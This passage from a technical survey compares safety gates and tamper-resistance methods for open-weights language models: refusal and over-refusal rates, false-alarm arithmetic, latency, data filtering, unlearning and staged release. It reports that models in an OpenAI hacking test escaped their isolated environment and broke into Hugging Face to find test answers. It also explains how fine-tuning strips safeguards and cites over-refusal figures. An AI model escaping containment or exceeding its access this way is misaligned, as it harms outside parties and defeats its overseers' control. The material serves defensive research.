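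The counting method also works for RefusalGate, which writes a fixed refusal and can log every alarm. It doesn't work for SafeDecoding and similar methods, because they change token probabilities without blocking anything. Testers can measure the effect of those methods only by comparing the same model with and without the gate. When testing a gate such as CARE, whose guard reads the user's question along with the answer, they should likewise give the guard the question exactly as the attacker sent it, not the original request.

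### Defences compared on the same models

Most results for individual methods come from the methods' own developers, but *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested three methods from other teams on four open-weights reasoning models. PSR has the model check its own text, SafePath starts the reasoning with a short safety reminder, and SafeRemind inserts reminders where the model seems about to settle on an answer.

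The tests used 2,500 harmful prompts from difficult benchmarks and 2,885 harmless ones. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered, then the percentage of harmless prompts that it refused, and lower is better for both.

| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
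| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

No method reduced both harmful answers and wrong refusals on any model, and the trade-off between them varied a lot. SafePath reduced harmful answers by 40 percentage points on Olmo and added 28 points of wrong refusals. On Phi-4, it reduced harmful answers by only 15 points and added 33 points of wrong refusals. PSR had no effect on Qwen3-8B, although its developers had reported a large improvement on Llama 3.1 8B with a different benchmark.

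Ri and colleagues suggest that these models largely settle on refusing or complying before they write out any reasoning. Given one answer that ended in a refusal and one that didn't, a probe that read the hidden state at the first reasoning token identified the refusal 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. A reminder then either does little or makes the model more cautious about everything.

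This result counts against gates that prompt the model to reconsider. The study didn't test gates that end the answer, and the result matters much less for them.

In their study of training-free methods, Si and colleagues measured safety, usefulness and resistance to attacks on the same models. These are some of their results for Mistral-7B:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | GCG attacks that succeeded | AutoDAN attacks that succeeded | Answer quality (out of 10) | Knowledge test |
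|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 78% | 76% | 8.2 | 55.6% |
| Safety system prompt | 90% | 23% | 10% | 61% | 7.8 | 52.1% |
| Goal, a longer prompt with examples | 99% | 38% | 1% | 0.5% | 8.9 | 32.8% |
| CAA-R, an activation edit | 75% | 19% | 39% | 10.5% | 5.6 | 55.6% |
| DoLa-H, which compares layers | 70% | 5% | 77% | 70.5% | 8.2 | 55.6% |
| ROSE, which subtracts scores | 82.5% | 12% | 18% | 25.5% | 7.2 | 52.4% |

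ROSE comes closest to a safety gate in the decoding loop. It runs the model a second time with a prompt that encourages bad behaviour and subtracts the resulting scores. On Mistral, it gave good protection against both attacks and caused few extra refusals, but the answers became somewhat worse. The longer prompt gave the best protection without changing the loop, but the model then refused 38% of the harmless requests and scored much lower on the knowledge test.

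ROSE had mixed results on newer models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 58% to 14%, but the model also refused fewer ordinary harmful requests, 83% instead of 90.5%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the refusal rate for these requests fell from 88% to 70%. Si and colleagues suspect that the second prompt fails to draw unsafe answers out of Llama 3, which would leave the method with little to subtract. An operator who tested only the attacks would miss that the gate had made the model less likely to refuse ordinary harmful requests.

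Combining methods still involved trade-offs. On Llama 2 7B, Si and colleagues rate the combination of a safety prompt, an activation edit and DoLa best overall. But it raised refusals of harmless requests from 40% to 83%, which would make it unusable for most chatbots. When ROSE replaced DoLa, the rate was 37% and the answers were only slightly worse.

There is better evidence for acting only after an alarm. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, used an activation edit to remove toxic language from Mistral-7B's output. Applying the edit at every token reduced the toxicity score from 50.4 to 31.4 but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts normal text, from 7.7 to 9.2. When a small classifier switched the edit on only for risky tokens, toxicity fell to 28.6 and perplexity rose only to 8.6. The gated edit was also stronger, so the comparison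 doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. But it is consistent with the results for CARE and SafeRI, where constant intervention also did more damage.

### Why most alarms can be false

A gate can be accurate and still be wrong in most of its alarms, because most people don't ask for anything harmful. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the gate catches 95. It also blocks 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 999. The share of correct alarms is

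95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

More than ten innocent users get a refusal for every harmful request that the gate stops. In general, if r is the share of harmful requests, c the share of these that the gate catches and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

correct alarms = r·c / [r·c + (1 − r)·f]

Catching every harmful request would raise the result only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing wrong blocks helps far more:

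| Harmless requests blocked | Wrong blocks per 100,000 requests | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic, which makes gates look better than they are. *StepShield* (2026) describes a detector that catches 95.4% of rule violations by AI agents and wrongly flags 5.6% of normal behaviour. Violations make up 8.1% of the paper's test set, so 60% of the detector's alarms are correct. If only 1 example in 1,000 were a violation, 1.7% of its alarms would be correct.

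Error rates also change with the subject. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of attempts to slip malicious instructions to an AI agent. It wrongly blocked about 10% of harmless cases in both tests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares small guard models on medical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones and ShieldGemma only 1.3%. The guards also gave stock refusals where the model could have written more careful ones, with explanations suited to the question.

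Companies that run guards on real traffic report flagging a much smaller share of requests than most benchmarks suggest. Anthropic's newest system flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial that didn't affect users, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%. Since the 0.05% includes any correct alarms, the rate of wrong blocks can't be higher than that. But this system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a gate for all kinds of harm would have to flag more. In the example with 100 harmful requests out of 100,000, a gate that flags 0.05% of requests flags only 50, so it must miss at least half of the harmful ones.

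*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Uber that checks whether messages to the company's AI agents, and the agents' replies, fit each agent's job. The paper reports that the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages. The guard also rejects 2.1% of prompts unread because they are too long. An operator should count these rejections too, since rejecting a harmless message for its length is also a wrong block.

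A second check can remove most false alarms. In the example with 1,094 alarms, suppose a slower classifier rechecks only the flagged requests and confirms the alarm for 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The gate then blocks about 90 harmful requests, down from 95, and about 50 harmless ones, so 64% of its blocks are correct. The slower classifier runs on only about 1% of the traffic.

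### Time, memory and throughput

The following timings come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) gives times for a filter that searches text for fixed patterns, run without competing traffic. *RealGuard* (2026) gives times for guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) gives times for general language models used as judges.

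| Type of gate | Added time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 0.24 ms per check | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Probe | 0.42 to 2.33 ms per token | Tests of Kelp and ADTGuard |
| Activation edit | 0.49 ms per token | Singh and colleagues |
| Subtracting a second set of scores | About 28 ms per token | Calculated from Si and colleagues |
| Guard model | 29 to 68 ms per check | *RealGuard* |
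| GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | 420 to 966 ms per check | *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* |

Time per answer can be misleading because defences change how much the model writes. Si and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B took an average of 8.6 seconds per answer without a defence and 10.8 seconds with the activation edit CAA-R. But the edited model also wrote 24% more text, and the time per token was 27 milliseconds in both cases. DoLa took a similar 10.4 seconds per answer, but its answers were shorter and each token took 44 milliseconds. ROSE doubled the time per token to 54 milliseconds because it runs the model twice.

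Guard models get slower when many checks arrive at once. Pal and colleagues measured their guard on a single accelerator chip, such as a GPU. At 5 checks per second, a typical check took 19 milliseconds and the slowest 1% took at least 77 milliseconds. At 50 checks per second, these times rose to 25 and 104 milliseconds. The slowest checks matter more for a gate that runs repeatedly. If an answer needs ten checks and delays are independent, there is a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) that at least one check is among the slowest 1%.

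Uber's guard is unusually fast for its size because it writes only one token and about 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions that it can cache. A guard that reads a new conversation each time can reuse less cached input.

The interval between checks largely determines how much hardware the guard needs. If a server writes 100 answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second, a check every 20 tokens means

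100 × 50 / 20 = 250 checks per second

This is five times the highest load that Pal and colleagues tested on one accelerator. Checking every 200 tokens would require only 25 checks per second, but would mean a longer wait or more unchecked text.

A smaller guard model can save little time and wrongly block many more harmless messages. Among the models Pal and colleagues compared, Qwen2.5-3B was the fastest, at 81 milliseconds, but it blocked between a third and a half of the harmless messages. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 95 milliseconds and blocked at most 1% of them. It is fast for its size because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. However, it let through slightly more attacks, 15% compared with 11%.

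All 30 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, which takes about 30 GB at one byte per parameter, the format Uber uses. An 8-billion-parameter guard needs about 16 GB at the more common two bytes per parameter, while Kelp's 20-million-parameter probe needs 40 MB. ROSE needs no second set of weights, but its second prompt and the stored results for it raised peak memory use by about 1 GB.

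A large host can save most of the computation by using a cheap check to decide when to run an expensive one. In one of Anthropic's systems, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a classifier that costs three times as much. Relative to running the expensive classifier on everything, the cost is

1/3 + 10% = 43%

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that cost, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which cut the cost of the whole system by another factor of eight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar results from other teams, which got most of a language model's accuracy for little more than the cost of a probe. Anthropic's earlier system added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the company's figures are comparable, its newest system adds less than 1%.

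A private user with one graphics card gains less from this approach, because the large classifier has to stay in memory even if it rarely runs. If the served model already fills most of the card, a probe may be the only gate that fits without slowing the system down.

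## Which defences are compatible with releasing the weights?

A defence can be compatible with open weights in the sense that a willing operator can run it on a downloaded model, or in the sense that it still works when the person who holds the weights wants to remove it, which is much harder to achieve. A gate in the decoding loop is compatible only in the first sense. For example, a school can run RefusalGate on a downloaded Qwen model, and students who use its homework assistant can't switch the gate off. But a student who downloads the same model at home has no gate unless they install one.

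Better code can't stop people from leaving the gate out. A gate with a perfect detector is as easy to omit as one with a poor detector, and packaging the gate in the model's repository only makes it the default for people whose software loads it from there.

### How much is a removable gate worth?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, says that releasing external safeguards is very valuable but leaves them off its list of safeguards specific to open weights. The list includes only safeguards that can be used with an open-weights release and are not trivial to disable, which rules out output filters. Its five entries are choosing the training data, training the model to resist changes, testing it under deliberate changes, releasing it in stages, and tracing it after release. Leaving filters out is mainly a decision about where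 research is lacking. Companies already develop them for closed models, and improving a filter doesn't stop someone from deleting it.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also list removing protective code among the ways malicious users get past safeguards. They add that the developer of an open-weights model can't be sure anyone will install a later fix. A company that finds a flaw in the gate around a closed model can fix it for every user at once. OpenAI can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

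Developers who publish weights often leave this part of the protection to the operator. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells developers and businesses that, in some contexts, they "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI calls the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems that run the model. The Qwen Team gives operators more help by also publishing the weights of its Qwen3Guard models.

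There is a good case for this division of labour. The operator knows who the users are, and a school needs different limits from a site for crime writers. The operator can also replace the guard model or change its threshold long after the developer has released the weights. The weakness is that a model card can only recommend a guard model, so a busy operator can skip it and a malicious one certainly will.

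The two positions differ mainly in how much credit they give a safeguard that stops only people who don't try to remove it. They hardly differ on the facts, since OpenAI's card also warns that determined attackers could train the refusals out of gpt-oss, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor withdraw access.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple way to think about this. In his mathematical model of release decisions, default safeguards have no effect on sophisticated attackers, who remove them. They reduce misuse by opportunistic users from m to

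(1 − δ)·m

where δ is the share of that misuse that the defaults deter. They also reduce the model's value to people who defend against attacks, by a share f, because safeguards sometimes get in the way of legitimate work.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 100 are determined and 900 are opportunistic, and δ is 0.3. The default gate stops 270 of the opportunistic people, or 27% of the total. But if each determined person does 100 times as much harm as an opportunistic one, total harm falls only from 10,900 units to 10,630, or about 2.5%. The gate could therefore be quite useful for preventing abusive messages but almost useless for preventing help with biological weapons.

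The value of δ could also fall after release, because an opportunistic user doesn't have to remove a gate if somebody else has already published a program without one. 10a Labs found many applications built on uncensored models. Commey recommends measuring deterrence separately from interference with legitimate work. This seems right, since a gate isn't worth shipping if it annoys many people and deters only a few. A developer with a good gate should still publish it, but should assume it is absent when estimating the worst that someone could do with the weights.

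### When defenders need to run without a provider's gate

Some people have legitimate reasons to avoid a gate. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack with leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

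A better text classifier probably wouldn't have solved this problem, because an attack command looks the same whether an intruder or an investigator pastes it into the prompt. The right response depends on who is asking and why, which the operator of a self-hosted model can know.

A provider can also loosen its gate for customers it has vetted. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Such access helps only if the customer has it before the emergency, and the customer still has to send its data to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

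Hugging Face also states that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That experience does not show that a self-hosted model should have no gate either, because an operator could write one that allows the analysis of attack code but still blocks other requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons.

The incident also shows the danger of switching safeguards off. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had a legitimate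 reason to work without the usual gate, but an operator that does so needs other protection, and OpenAI's isolation was inadequate.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A defence that must work even when the user doesn't want it has to be in the weights or take effect before the user gets them. One option is to filter the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject, the model will know less about it, so there is less for anyone to extract later.

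In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. This filter is crude and also removes many harmless biology texts. In the last phase, a gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

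The standard test can overstate what a model has learned. Each question has four answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used versions of the test that remove most of these shortcuts. On the version that shows the model one answer at a time, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them, or training them further on new data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after pretraining.

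In absolute terms, this is still a modest obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Casper and colleagues also note that such attacks can be cheap, and they are unsure how much the need for suitable training text would hold an attacker back. It is also unclear whether filtering works as well on much larger models, which can learn more from the same amount of text.

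Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. This matters for models that can use a search engine, although a person who has found the right paper can also read it without a model.

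How well filtering works also depends on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and much less well for very narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. It would do little about the burglar's request, because a developer would have to remove ordinary facts about windows and locks. Hacking is similarly hard to filter, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

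A filter in a real release may also be weaker than one in a research paper. OpenAI reused a filter it had built for GPT-4o on gpt-oss's training data, focusing on dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely state in model cards how much text they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

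Newer results are mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies data filtering to models that process protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

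*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the reason for that resistance. A model that has never seen a harmful text may still have learned related things that make the text easy to learn. The paper constructs a case in which a model has no information about the removed data but recovers the ability in a single training step. It also argues that the number of steps depends heavily on how the weights represent the function the model computes (the parameterisation).

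A model with one weight shows how a defence can slow training without changing the model's initial outputs. Let its output be y = c·w, where c is fixed and training adjusts w. The gradient is proportional to c, so one training step changes w by an amount proportional to c, and y by an amount proportional to c². With c = 0.1 instead of 1, each step moves the output only 1% as far, so the same learning takes about 100 times as many steps. The two versions produce the same outputs before training if w starts 10 times larger in the version with c = 0.1. An attacker who notices the difference can compensate by taking larger steps.

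In the paper's experiments, a change of parameterisation gave O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model the same apparent tamper resistance as their strongly filtered one, using little compute. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once researchers account for this. This is a serious objection to measuring safety by counting training steps, but a weaker one to filtering itself, because a filtered model still lacks the filtered-out knowledge when someone downloads it, and an attacker still has to find text that can supply it. Developers should test filtered models against attackers who adapt their training method to the model.

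*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text, all during pretraining. The resulting one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. This is a large gain, but the objection about parameterisation could also apply to this method. The extra training might work partly by putting the weights in a state where standard fine-tuning is slow, and a different training method might then be much faster.

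### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to make an existing model safer. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from the model, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard hard to undo. Both are attractive because they don't require the developer to repeat pretraining.

Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, trains a model so that harmful text produces scrambled hidden states, while harmless text produces the same ones as before. O'Brien and colleagues found that it protected unmodified models about as well as filtering did. It also made models bad at using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering can't do.

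Unlearning is easy to undo. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites research that reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Developers often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods had survived only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

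Even harmless fine-tuning can remove the safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked knowledge of biological threats. A school that wants to keep the safeguard could therefore remove it without noticing by fine-tuning the model on its own textbooks. A gate that uses a separate guard model would still work after fine-tuning because the guard reads only text, but the school would have to retest a gate that uses a probe.

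Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best protection across O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also put the relevant information in the prompt could defeat every combination of defences. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, which gave no clear benefit over filtering. It often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the false texts still made the models more familiar with biology.

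Only one skilled person has to defeat any safeguard in the weights, because that person can publish the modified model for everyone else. How hard the safeguard is for a typical user to remove therefore matters much less than how hard it is for the most capable person willing to share the result.

### A safety patch outside the weights

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes safety policy patching, which has a similar purpose to unlearning but which a user can remove about as easily as a gate. The patch is a sequence of 50 learned vectors that the operator's code puts in front of every prompt. In Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the size of the model. It works like an instruction to answer safely, except that training isn't limited to the vectors of real words.

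To train the patch, Arif and colleagues collect answers from a safer model and adjust the 50 vectors until the original model imitates them. They then train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that the patched model prefers the safer model's answer to its own unsafe one. The original weights never change. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the researchers compared the patch with LoRA adapters:

| Method | Trained numbers | Toxicity score | Extra time to generate text |
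|---|---|---|---|
| Larger LoRA adapter | 40 million | 0.21 | 24% |
| Smallest LoRA adapter | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 22.5% |
| Patch | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 2.5% |

The score without any of these methods was 0.78, so the patch achieved most of the larger adapter's benefit. An operator could avoid the extra time the adapters take by merging them into the weights permanently, but that would be model surgery.

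The patch also made overly compliant models refuse harmful requests about as often as models specially trained to be safer. This is more encouraging than SafeNudge's result on an uncensored model, though Arif and colleagues didn't test models whose refusals had been deliberately removed.

Patches for different problems don't combine well. A patch against toxic language reduced the toxicity rate on a set of difficult prompts from 100% to 43%. When Arif and colleagues averaged it with a patch against gender bias, the rate went back to 100%. When they trained the bias patch to follow the toxicity patch and used both, the rate was 83%, which doesn't fit well with their conclusion that simple concatenation can combine patches. Training a single patch on one problem and then on both gave a rate of 58%.

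A developer could send such a patch to every operator within hours of discovering a problem. Unlike most gates, the patch needs no classifier, but it affects every request, including harmless ones. A user who doesn't want the patch can leave it out and immediately have the original model back, whereas restoring knowledge to a filtered model requires training text, computation and some skill.

### Releasing in stages

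A developer can also delay releasing the weights. In a staged release, the model might first be available only through a hosted service, then to selected researchers, and finally to everyone. During the hosted stage, a gate works even against users with bad intentions. The developer can study what people try to do with the model and cancel the next stage if necessary.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers move to a more open stage only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The paper acknowledges that no common standard exists for such decisions, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

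OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show the kind of evidence a developer could demand. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Its safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. In most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weights model came close to the fine-tuned version without any modification of its own. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weights model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

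A model's marginal risk is the risk that its release adds beyond that of existing models. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5%, the total would rise by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Attack methods also improve after a release, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Some methods offer a compromise between a hosted service and a full release. In split deployment, the user runs some of the model's layers and the developer runs the rest on a server, where the developer could also run a gate. Each token then requires communication with the server, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Hardware locking restricts a model to particular secure chips. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Casper and colleagues write that current systems can handle only models with tens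 of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion. None of these methods gives users the freedom of an open-weights release.

Delay is useful only if someone uses the time. Commey considers a release in which selected defenders, such as the maintainers of important software, receive the model before the public. They benefit fully only if they finish their protective work before the public release and before attackers obtain a similar model by other means. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the early period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

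μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)·τ)]

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2. An early period of three months then succeeds 35% of the time, six months 52% and a year 64%. Even an unlimited period succeeds only 68% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Doubling μ to 4 raises the success rate of a six-month period to 74%, so helping defenders work faster can achieve more than a longer delay.

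Although these rates are assumed rather than measured, the model illustrates why a single figure for "delay" can mislead. Withholding the weights may hardly slow a government that can steal them or build a similar language model, but it may keep them from an opportunistic criminal or a small hospital's security team for years.

### Tracing models after release

Provenance methods help people find out where a model came from and how it has changed. They can help a hosting site or an investigator identify copies of a dangerous model, but they can't stop a model from giving harmful answers.

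The watermark in the transformers library, which changes token scores during generation, is as easy to remove as a gate. A more durable watermark has to be in the weights, either as an unusual behaviour that a tester can trigger or as a faint pattern in their values. Developers have to balance durability against secrecy, since a pattern that survives many changes is usually easier to notice.

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's origin without a watermark. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Hugging Face could use such methods to find renamed copies of a model it has removed for breaking its rules. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from such sites a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. A motivated user can still find a copy elsewhere,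 and no provenance method reveals what someone does with a model on a private computer.

A willing operator, such as a company that downloads a model with a familiar name, may want to use provenance to check that nobody has altered the model. Cryptographic proofs of training could eventually let a developer show that a model came from a particular training process without publishing all the details.

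The following table compares these defences in the three situations that an operator or developer may face.

| Defence | A host wants protection from its users | A private user wants protection | A private user wants the defence gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in the decoding loop | Strong option, because users can't change the code | Useful if it is easy to install and rarely blocks harmless requests | No protection |
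| Safety policy patch | Useful, but one patch may weaken another | Useful, with a tiny download and little delay | No protection |
| Filtered pretraining data | Useful for a few dangerous subjects, but may remove legitimate knowledge | The same, with nothing to install | Best evidence of resistance, but disputed, and the user can supply the missing knowledge |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Useful, but the host's own fine-tuning can undo it | The same | A small obstacle for a skilled user |
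| Staged release | Time to find problems before the host receives the weights | The same, but with a longer wait | Works only until the weights are public |
| Provenance tracking | Can help confirm which model the host has downloaded | The same, if the download site runs the checks | No direct protection, but can help sites remove harmful copies |
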